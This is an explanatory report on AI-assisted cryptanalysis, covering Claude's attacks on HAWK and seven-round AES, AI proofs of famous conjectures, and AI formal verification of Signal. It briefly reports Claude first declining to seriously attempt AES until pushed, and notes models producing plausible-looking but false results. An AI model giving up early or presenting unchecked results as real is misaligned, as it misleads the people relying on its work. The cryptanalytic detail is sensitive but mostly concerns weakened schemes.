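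Their attack exploited extra information in the public keys. Each user had to publish where their secret path sent certain points so that both could arrive at the same shared secret. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 about gluing elliptic curves together into more complicated objects. The theorem let them test a guess about one small part of the path without knowing the rest, so an attacker could recover the secret piece by piece.

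This supports the argument in two ways. The weakness came from the extra structure that made key exchange possible, and the crucial theorem had been in print for 25 years in a part of mathematics that few cryptographers read. A system that has read nearly everything might well be good at finding such connections. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, which combined tools that specialists already had, looks like a modest example.

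The break of SIKE is weaker evidence about RSA or even ML-KEM. SIKE was a young scheme that reviewers had not yet approved, and it had an unusual weakness: it published extra points on its curves. The attack relied on those points and didn't solve the general problem of finding a path between two curves without them. A better precedent for a breakthrough on an old problem is the discrete logarithm, the family of problems behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange and, in another form, elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2013 Antoine Joux and three colleagues found a far faster method for one variety, based on number systems called finite fields of small characteristic, which cryptographers had studied since the 1980s. The method didn't break the varieties in common use.

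### How much labour AI adds

The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new research, received about 2,300 submissions in 2025. The AI Frontiers commentator infers that the field has a few thousand active researchers and that perhaps a few hundred of them work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. The commentator adds that AI models may be less clever than the best of these researchers but are far more persistent in following every lead.

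The count leaves out intelligence agencies and the many number theorists who have worked on factoring for its own sake, so it is more persuasive for lattices and codes than for RSA. Still, AI attempts are cheap compared with specialists' salaries. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model on ten mathematical problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each solution cost less than $2,000. Anthropic spent $100,000 on its July cryptanalysis. If 300 specialists cost $150,000 each a year, the same $45 million would pay for 22,500 attempts at $2,000 each.

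But Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. If it tried 500 problems to get ten solutions, each solution cost $100,000. Thousands of runs of one model will also tend to try the same ideas. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao describing "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". This is a good way to find an overlooked combination of known methods, but it is less clear that it produces the kind of new idea that a fast factoring method would probably require.

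### Is a successful attack really easy to check?

Models have improved quickly at programming and mathematics partly because computers can check their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Cryptanalysis seems ideal for this because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't. The commentator adds that laboratories can start with weakened ciphers and raise the difficulty with each generation, since a model that fails every time learns nothing.

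This is right for a practical break, as the RSA-260 factor showed. But most cryptanalysis produces attacks that nobody can run, so someone has to check whether they would take as much computation as claimed. Two researchers spent nearly a month verifying one of Anthropic's July attacks, according to Slashdot. In a passage reproduced by skybrian-links, Green similarly said that many of the exciting mathematical results came with a machine-checkable proof or a counterexample that anyone could check by calculation, while the rest needed slow expert review. He expected cryptanalysis short of a devastating break to keep needing slow review for a while.

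Small versions of a cryptographic problem help only if results on them predict results at full size. The failed June attack on HAWK occasionally succeeded at a toy size of 8 but never at 16. In factoring, a model can earn full reward on short keys with textbook methods, so short keys don't reward finding a new method. A laboratory could instead reward the model for beating the best known method, but successes would then become rare again. Easy checking means that a catastrophic attack could be confirmed with little effort, and it probably helps models become good cryptanalysts, but it doesn't guarantee a series of gradually harder training problems leading from today's results to a break of RSA.

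### Four mathematical results that moved opinion

In April Quanta Magazine could still report that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. That judgement lasted only a few months.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was the first of the famous problems to be disproved. It concerns maps that move points by polynomial formulas, which use only addition and multiplication. It claims that if a certain measure of how such a map stretches space is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. This is the most securely verified of the four results, because anyone with algebra software can calculate the measure and check that two different points land in the same place. The two-dimensional case remains open.

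The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. On the same day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on breakdowns in forced fluid equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, which may be why the AI Frontiers commentator treats the problem as solved. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) described how the researchers used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a proper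 explanation. In November the Hindustan Times still counted only one of the seven prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day after its release. The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the hypothesis to a larger family of functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 modules of the proof and confirmed that it covers the generalised version for Dirichlet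 L-functions, which track primes in evenly spaced sequences, but not the broader conjectures that sometimes go by the same name.

So the proof is almost certainly correct. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut it to about 76,000 lines. But *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the argument, and that in early December the institute that awards the prize hadn't decided what to do about it.

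Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP differs from VNP, a problem that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square table of numbers, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can do the same for the permanent. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic warned that no human mathematician had checked its proof. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, Lean confirms the statements in the code, but somebody still has to check that they match the paper's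 claims.

The pace mattered more to Aaronson than any single theorem. In his 25 November post, he compared that week to how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress. Freedom Bunker (2026) also quotes his hope that it would stay within the little corner of the world that deals with hard maths problems.

### From theorems to attacks

None of these four results breaks any encryption. The Riemann hypothesis has the strongest popular association with codes, because both involve primes, but a proof of it gives no method of factoring. Mathematicians have long been able to design algorithms on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and a proof confirms that assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a primality test that is always fast and correct if the generalised hypothesis holds, and anybody could run it without waiting for a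 proof. If the hypothesis led to a fast way of factoring, attackers could also have used that method without a proof, and RSA would have failed decades ago.

The VP versus VNP result shows that computing the permanent is hard, which is the opposite of what an attack on encryption would need. Another of the AI results, which Aaronson listed in August in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, also shows hardness. It proves that in the worst case, even rough answers are hard to get for the Closest Vector Problem, which asks for the point of a lattice nearest to a given position. Neither theorem protects a real system, because the permanent has no role in RSA or ML-KEM, and hard worst cases don't guarantee that the particular lattices in a cryptographic scheme are hard. Still, many of the AI theorems that people cite as a threat to encryption are about what computers can't do.

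A more basic difference is that most experts expected the Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture to be true, so a proof probably existed, whereas nobody knows whether a fast factoring method exists. The chance that AI breaks RSA is the chance that a usable method exists multiplied by the chance that AI finds it if one exists. Better mathematicians, human or artificial, raise only the chance of finding it.

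One good reply from people who take the threat seriously is that AI has also found things experts didn't expect to exist. The Jacobian counterexample is one. The faster method for 3-SAT that overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more relevant because it is an algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI also claimed faster methods for two of the most important calculations in computing, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Root.cz notes that the main claims come with Lean proofs and that the methods' practical value depends on how well they run on real hardware.

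OpenAI's Fourier method shows that AI can find algorithms as well as proofs, but the gain is far smaller than an attacker needs. OpenAI says the method cuts the work from about n·log(n) steps to n·√log(n). For a million data points, that is a reduction by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring any overheads. Breaking RSA-2048 takes 2^112 operations, and a very large data centre could manage 2^70, so a new method would have to cut the work by a factor of more than four trillion.

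A method can be efficient only in theory even if its exponent is well below 100. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical method that takes n^10 steps for a key of n bits. At a billion billion operations a second, it would need 41 million years to break RSA-2048. With n^7 steps, the same machine would finish in under two days. Later work sometimes lowers a method's exponent. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found the first test for primes that is provably always efficient, and within a few years others had reduced the exponent in its guaranteed running time from about 12 to about 6. Cryptographers would therefore be right to treat an n^10 method as an emergency, even if it couldn't yet break an RSA-2048 key in practice.

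Another reply is that a system able to prove that no fast method exists for computing the permanent might find it comparatively easy to discover one for factoring. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* points out that it is much harder to prove that no fast method exists than to present one. The reply seems plausible to me only if a fast factoring method exists, and the theorems don't show whether one does.

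The new theorems may also provide tools that are useful in other fields. According to Root.cz, many of the November results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers. Nobody has shown that this framework helps with factoring or lattices. But SIKE was broken using a theorem that its author hadn't proved with cryptography in mind, so it would be rash to assume that the new mathematics has no uses outside its original field.

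Green is fairly optimistic about the timing, but he makes an exception for this scenario. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, unless it undermines all of the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

The AI Frontiers commentator wants people to prepare now, and compares the situation to 1994, when researchers started planning for quantum attacks long before anyone could build the machine. The comparison is only partly right, because Shor had already found the quantum attack and researchers lacked only a computer to run it on. An attack found by AI could run on existing computers, but nobody knows whether such an attack exists.

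## The view that AI cryptanalysis will strengthen cryptography

Cryptographers come to trust an algorithm when many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Supporters of the third view expect AI to help expose weak algorithms sooner and give people better reasons to trust the rest. Daniele Micciancio, a lattice specialist at the University of California, San Diego, and a CIRG member, told Metz that people have always stress-tested cryptography and that AI makes this easier. He expects this to lead to better designs and a better understanding of the mathematics. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), another member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, wrote that using AI to look for weaknesses "is a must" because it is better to find them before adversaries do. Anthropic has acted on this view by publishing its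 July attacks, and Knodel says that it privately showed its lattice findings to several cryptographers before releasing them in November.

Matthew Green's argument for this view, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, depends on timing. The industry is already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to post-quantum algorithms and is still choosing some of them. A weakness found now may only change which algorithms people install, whereas one found in ten years would force them to replace algorithms already in use. In the best case, he wrote, cryptographers will gain real confidence in the hard mathematical problems they have chosen.

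The timing argument is stronger for signatures than for key exchange. NIST is still evaluating new signature schemes, and ML-DSA is barely in use. But ML-KEM already helps protect most of the human traffic that Cloudflare handles, so a serious flaw in it would be discovered after it was already widely used.

### Attacking candidates before anyone adopts them

Designers who enter a NIST contest publish a full specification, and some also publish weakened versions as challenges. A reviewer can give a model all this and the research literature and have it search for an attack. HAWK left the contest after Anthropic did this. Greg Wetmore of Entrust, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, took the withdrawal as evidence that the process had worked exactly as intended. He compared it to the 2022 break of SIKE in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

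The claim that the old review process worked is a generous reading of the SIKE episode, since reviewers had missed the flaw for years, and Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. A better argument for this position is that an AI reviewer that routinely searched areas of mathematics far from cryptography might have found the attack much earlier.

If a strong model spends months attacking ML-KEM and finds nothing, that also gives people a little more reason to trust the scheme, but only if somebody publishes the failure and describes what the model tried. In an opinion article on 20 November, Chris Peikert asked AI laboratories to publish such failures and describe the attempts. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports his view that the lack of this information was fuelling speculation and could drive people away from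 sound schemes. Ten days after Peikert's article, Anthropic said it had been unable to find faster attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA using today's computers, though how reassuring that is depends on how hard it looked.

People's capacity to check results may limit how much of this testing is useful. Claude developed its attack on weakened AES in about a week, and people then spent much longer checking it. Green finds that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. A thousand models working in parallel could produce more results than the few people who can tell the difference are able to check.

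### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has already helped defenders with formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Verification used to take experts years even for fairly small programs, so few developers attempted it.

In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal, the protocol used by the Signal app and WhatsApp. They called this the first time anyone had verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol by any method, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, had presented a similar project with Signal in June.

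The researchers first worked with models to write Signal's security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed every goal. Two of the goals are that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and that the conversation becomes secure again once the thief loses access. The agents also described in Lean how the processor handles its instructions and memory. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof about the protocol and another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program follows it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The whole project took four weeks.

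Lean checks those 6.5 million lines automatically, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to trust the specifications and the description of the processor, which together run to about 26,000 lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that when the researchers put two old bugs back into the program, the system proved that each one violated a security goal. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that it examined.

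The proof covers a small test program built on Signal's code and leaves out key generation. It also assumes that the underlying algorithms are secure, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains. If somebody broke both the elliptic curve and the lattice scheme that Signal uses, the proof would still be correct, but the messages would be readable. Proofs like this protect people from implementation flaws and from mistakes in combining algorithms, but they can't show that factoring or a lattice problem is hard.

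Such proofs are also becoming cheap. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof for software that included ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. It puts the average cost at a few dollars per line of program code, so a library of 5,000 lines might cost around $20,000. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using the same tools on the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure.

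The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". In one example from February 2026, the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) reported that the formal specification of ML-KEM in a library called libcrux computed a different function from the one in NIST's standard. A flawless proof would therefore have certified the wrong algorithm. The consultancy added that the developers had set their tools to accept the relevant step without checking it, while their status file listed that part as verified.

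AI help with designing new algorithms is mostly a hope so far. Green thinks that if models learn to break symmetric ciphers, they will probably also be able to strengthen them. A designer could have models attack thousands of variants and keep the ones they fail to break. But a model that designs a scheme and then reviews it may miss the same weakness both times. Public-key schemes would be harder to improve this way, because there are few suitable hard problems to build on.

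### When longer keys help

Designers can often respond to a better attack by increasing the algorithm's parameters, such as its key size. Whether this works depends on how quickly the attacker's work grows with the size of the key. The attack on HAWK roughly halves its bits of security, so a version rated at 128 bits would fall to 64. Green points out that doubling the key sizes could in theory fix this, because the attack still takes exponential time. The attacker would again need about 2^128 operations. Longer keys are a serious drawback for HAWK, though, because its main attraction was efficiency. Designers of symmetric ciphers can similarly add rounds.

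Longer keys are close to useless against a fast polynomial-time attack, in which the work grows only as a fixed power of the key length. Suppose an attacker could break an n-bit RSA key in n^3 steps. A 2048-bit key would take about 8.6 billion steps, which a laptop could do in seconds. To push the work back up to 2^112 steps, the key's owner would need a key of about 170 billion bits, or more than 20 gigabytes. The textbook method of decrypting with an RSA key also takes roughly n^3 steps, so the owner would have to do about as much work to decrypt a message as the attacker would to break the key.

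Longer keys would help more against a slower polynomial-time attack. If the attack took n^10 steps for an n-bit key, doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work by 1,024 and the user's by only about eight. That could give defenders a few more years, but they would still be relying on no human or AI finding an attack with a lower exponent.

### The replacement has to rest on different mathematics

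When longer keys no longer help, defenders have to switch to an algorithm that doesn't share the old one's weakness. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum key exchange, and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature, both depend on structured lattices. Anthropic's November result therefore concerned both, although it came nowhere near breaking either. A practical attack on the same structure could break both at once.

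CIRG's advice addresses this danger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, CIRG urged NIST to prioritise standardising diverse designs and encouraged organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Google and Cloudflare did this in their 2019 trial by pairing SIKE with X25519, so the later attack on SIKE was not enough on its own to read those connections.

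Today's usual combination of X25519 and ML-KEM will lose this protection once someone builds a large quantum computer, because the connection will then depend entirely on lattices. Hash-based schemes such as SLH-DSA are a good alternative for signatures, but key exchange has fewer options. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, but Green singles out codes and lattices as areas where people may well have missed attacks.

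Schemes can also look more independent than they are, as RSA and elliptic curves did before Shor's algorithm. If AI found an equally general method for ordinary computers, it might break every algorithm in a set chosen for diversity. In Minicrypt, there would be no secure key exchange to switch to.

### Somebody has to publish the attack

Finding a weakness strengthens cryptography only if defenders learn about it, and cryptographers have kept important discoveries secret before. By 1974, the IBM team that designed DES, the American encryption standard before AES, knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how a cipher scrambles similar inputs. The team kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, and academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. IBM had protected DES against it, but designers elsewhere hadn't known to do the same, and the Japanese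 cipher FEAL proved very weak against the technique.

AI could produce a secret of the same kind. A laboratory that finds an attack gains prestige by publishing it and has customers who want to know about it, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group gains far more by keeping it secret. While the attack stayed secret, the public evidence would become more misleading every year, as outsiders reported more failed attacks, trusted the algorithm more and used it to protect more data.

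A laboratory may have good reason to delay publication while others prepare, and CIRG offers advice on how to do this. But no one is required to bring cases to it. At the end of November, it hadn't explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

### Defenders need models as good as the attackers'

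Peikert also asked the laboratories to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to use them properly. Green had tried at least one unreleased model, but he had neither Claude Mythos nor Anthropic's budget. If outsiders can test algorithms only with last year's model, their failure to find a weakness is little evidence that this year's model would fail too.

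A laboratory can deal with part of this problem by letting cryptographers use a new model for several months before selling access to everyone else. The cryptographers could find many of the attacks that customers would later find. This would not protect against a government that trains an equally good model, or against thieves who steal one.

Even with equal models, defenders have more work to do than attackers. They have to examine every algorithm that people rely on, check each apparent attack and then get replacements into billions of devices. An attacker needs only one method that works and can test it on a real key.

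## Attacks that AI has found on proposed and weakened algorithms

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works against a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. Anthropic also described early results against weakened versions of two other ciphers and helped release a benchmark that tests language models on cryptanalysis. None of this endangers anyone's data today, but Anthropic published the prompts, the costs and the amount of human help, so outsiders can see how the model found its attacks and judge their quality.

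### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the grid of all points whose coordinates are whole numbers. Many different sets of arrows, called bases, can generate the same grid. In two dimensions, steps forwards or backwards along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reach every point, and so can steps along (5, 3) and (3, 2). In HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the secret key is a basis of a grid with 1,024 dimensions. The public key gives the lengths of those arrows and the angles between them, but not the arrows themselves.

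In the two-dimensional example, the public key would consist of the arrows' squared lengths, 34 and 13, and a third number, 21 (5 × 3 + 3 × 2), which fixes the angle between them. An attacker has to find arrows with whole-number coordinates that match these three numbers. Since 34 is 5² + 3² and 13 is 3² + 2², this takes a few seconds by hand. For HAWK-512, the designers estimated that the best known attack would take about 2^150 elementary steps.

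An automorphism of a lattice is a movement that preserves all distances and takes the lattice exactly onto itself. Examples for the square grid are a 90-degree turn around one of its points and a reflection in a diagonal. The whole-number grid has a vast number of automorphisms, which are obvious when the grid is seen straight on. An attacker has only the lengths and angles of a skewed basis, which hide nearly all the automorphisms.

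Van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* (2025) that finding one of the hidden automorphisms would make the attacker's problem much smaller. Reflecting a square grid in a diagonal leaves the points on that diagonal in place, and those points form a lattice with only one dimension. Similarly, a suitable automorphism of HAWK-512's lattice leaves a 512-dimensional lattice in place, and the attacker can work out a secret key from its shortest arrows. Van Gent and Pulles calculated that this would halve HAWK's bits of security. But they had no way to find such an automorphism from the public key, so they concluded that HAWK was unaffected.

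Claude found a way to get the missing automorphism. HAWK groups its coordinates into sums of powers of a single number, written ζ (zeta). Earlier attacks on the underlying problem used a transformation of these sums called complex conjugation. Claude used a different one, which replaces ζ with −ζ and so flips the sign of every odd power. This turns the secret key into another basis, and a matrix V records the difference between the two. The attacker doesn't know V, but V must satisfy a set of linear equations whose coefficients the attacker can calculate from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with 512 dimensions instead of 1,024, and V is one of its shortest arrows. Once the attacker finds V, they can use it to get the automorphism.

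*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that this works for every size of HAWK. The attacker finds V with a method Léo Ducas published in 2023 that handles about half of a lattice's dimensions at a time. For HAWK-512, the attacker never has to search for a shortest arrow in more than 257 dimensions.

Most of the ideas in the attack were already known, as Green noted on Cryptography Engineering, and two of them came from Ducas and Ludo Pulles, who are both HAWK designers. The new idea was to look for V in the smaller lattice. This is modest compared with a fast factoring method, but specialists who knew all the other ideas had missed it.

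### What halving the key strength means

By the usual estimate, finding a shortest arrow takes about 22 percent longer with each extra dimension. The best earlier attack on HAWK-512 had to search in 452 dimensions. The new attack removes 195 of them, which makes each search about 2^57 times faster. It may need up to four million searches, compared with about 500 before, which offsets some of the gain. On a more detailed count, Straznickas and Weis put the total at no more than 2^108 steps, down from 2^150. For HAWK-1024, the larger version, the total falls from 2^288 to 2^182.

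These figures represent a loss of 28 and 37 percent of the bits of security. "Halved" better describes the researchers' less cautious estimates of about 2^81 and 2^147, which assume that lattice algorithms perform as well as they usually do in practice. The lower estimate, 2^81, is about 2.4 × 10^24 elementary steps, and companies already do more calculations than that to train a leading AI model. It leaves out the considerable work of moving data in and out of memory, which would make a real attack on HAWK-512 harder, but the security margin is still much thinner than a new standard should have.

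Anthropic ran the full attack only on HAWK-256, a smaller version that HAWK's designers provided for cryptanalysts to attack and never meant for real use (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Anthropic's post, the expected work to recover a HAWK-256 key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The paper's table starts from 2^62 and counts a single search, which would make the factor about 17 million. The attack recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores.

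The attack's running time still grows exponentially with size. On a single core, the program took 1.4 seconds at size 32, 19 seconds at size 64 and 8.6 minutes at size 128. At size 256 it took hours on 96 cores. The researchers did not attempt size 512. They also showed that the method doesn't work on Falcon, a related lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardizing.

### How HAWK left the contest

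The person who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of Claude worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another kept working on it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it gave an attack. The person mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Straznickas and Weis state that they mainly directed, organised and checked the AI's work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

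In May 2026, HAWK had been one of nine schemes to reach the third round of the contest, after 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). It was the only one based on lattices. In its report on the previous round, NIST had said that known techniques for this kind of problem "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number systems, but it had also asked for more analysis.

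Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and made it public on NIST's mailing list on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the first message. The designers had already had weeks to study the attack, so the withdrawal was not as fast as it looks.

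How much NIST lost is debatable. Green thought HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. But five months before the attack, Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, had not expected NIST to choose it, because NIST already had one lattice-based standard, ML-DSA, and was preparing another based on Falcon.

HAWK would probably have lost some of its security margin in 2026 even without Claude, because specialists were also making progress against it. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, presented another attack two days after Anthropic's announcement. The attack built on earlier work with quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Hengyi Luo, who had previously helped to find a different symmetry in HAWK, announced a third attack. For HAWK-512, both of these attacks would require searches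 in 385 dimensions, which makes them considerably weaker than Claude's. Mureau and Pellet-Mary noticed that all three attacks lead to lattices of nearly the same shape, and suspected that the attacks are related.

This makes the HAWK discovery less remarkable, but it is still impressive that someone who was not a lattice expert used a model to find a better attack than specialists had found in years of studying the problem, and that it took less than a week of machine time.

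### Seven rounds of AES

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier attacks on shortened versions of AES take roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. A laptop could do 2^16 operations almost instantly. Attacking six rounds takes about 17 million times as many operations as attacking five, and attacking seven takes about a billion billion times as many as attacking six.

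Claude improved a type of attack called meet-in-the-middle. Suppose a simple cipher scrambles a message with one 20-bit key and then scrambles the result with another. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^40 attempts, or about a trillion. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message with each of the million or so possible first keys and store the results in a table. Then she decrypts the encrypted message with each possible second key and looks up the result in the table. A match in the middle reveals both keys after about two million operations, but she has to store a large table.

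AES is too complicated for such a direct match. Attackers instead store fingerprints that summarise how the middle rounds treat a whole group of related messages. At one stage of the best earlier attack of this kind, the attacker had to try 256 values and look up a fingerprint for each. Claude designed a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. This fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude made up for that by saving time elsewhere. Anthropic says the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how one measures the running time.

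An 800-fold gain amounts to less than 10 bits. According to Green, the new attack takes 2^89 cipher operations, and the victim also has to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. At 16 bytes each, these messages total about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes, which would fill around four billion 20-terabyte drives for every person on Earth. The victim would also do about 65,000 times as much work as the attacker. Fluri and colleagues list an older seven-round attack that needs 2^99 operations but only 2^97 messages, so the new attack needs less computation but 256 times as much data.

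Full AES, which is used nearly everywhere, has three more rounds than the version Claude attacked. Some headlines made this easy to miss. Slashdot's, for example, mentioned flaws in "Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms", which a reader could easily take to mean full AES.

The researcher who ran the AES project contributed even less mathematics than the one on HAWK. At first Claude didn't take the task seriously and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Claude then reorganized its own work to look for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds of AES. When the researcher asked for seven, Claude worked for three days with only three further substantial prompts. One stopped it from switching to a different cipher, and the other two told it to aim for publishable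 research instead of easy results. Claude spent a few more days refining the attack and produced about a billion tokens (the word fragments language models write in) in total.

This is a good reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a model's failures. Claude found an improvement after the researcher insisted that it keep looking. If the researcher had accepted its first answer, Anthropic could have reported that its best model had attacked AES and found nothing.

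### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Anyone with a large enough server can check the HAWK attack by generating a HAWK-256 key, running Anthropic's program and seeing whether it recovers a key that produces valid signatures. The AES attack can't be tested this way, so a reviewer has to check on paper that the fingerprint stays the same for all 256 values, that wrong guesses rarely produce a match, and that the count of operations is complete. A computer can test the first two points on small examples, but operations missing from the count could eliminate much of a 200-fold speed-up. Green thought it unclear how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out all the details.

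The two Anthropic researchers who checked the AES attack spent nearly a month on it. They were not cryptographers, and they spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the result and writing the paper. Specialists would presumably have been faster. But Anthropic says its team had spent most of the past few months checking Claude's results, and it expects academic cryptographers to face the same problem soon.

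AI assistance also makes it harder to credit ideas correctly, according to Straznickas and Weis, who thanked HAWK's designers for helping them attribute parts of the attack. A model trained on the literature may reuse someone's idea without citing the source, and the person running the model may not know the field well enough to notice.

This difficulty affects how much warning defenders would get. The early signs of a break would probably look more like the AES result than like a recovered key, so an important one could go unreviewed for a long time.

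### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic's preliminary result on LEA is arguably more impressive than the one on AES. LEA is a lightweight cipher for small devices. It is part of an international standard, and its full version has 24 rounds. Anthropic says the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 units of work, so nobody could run it. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about 17 gigabytes of data, and recovers a key in a few hours at most on a desktop computer.

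Claude also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that competed with AES in the 1990s. Earlier attacks on six rounds needed more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Claude improved attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by smaller amounts, each less than a factor of ten.

The LEA attack runs from start to finish, so Anthropic could test it on randomly chosen keys and is much more confident in it than in an attack that exists only on paper. But it described both the LEA and the Serpent attacks in a few sentences, without explaining the methods. For LEA, it was still working out how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover and how well the method extends to 14 rounds. It promised to publish the details later. Until outsiders can examine them, readers have only Anthropic's account of both results.

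Neither attack comes close to breaking the full cipher. LEA has 11 more rounds than the version Claude attacked, and Serpent has 26 more. If LEA's extra rounds increase the computation needed as steeply as AES's do, the attack poses no threat to LEA's users. But designers of lightweight ciphers like LEA tend to leave smaller security margins to save power, so LEA deserves further study.

### Testing five models on 191 schemes

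Anthropic chose which attacks to announce and didn't say in its post how many algorithms Claude attacked without success. CryptanalysisBench gives a better idea of the success rate because it reports failures too. For the benchmark, Fluri and colleagues from several universities and Anthropic collected 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly from four NIST contests. The schemes include ciphers, hash functions, signature schemes and methods for exchanging keys.

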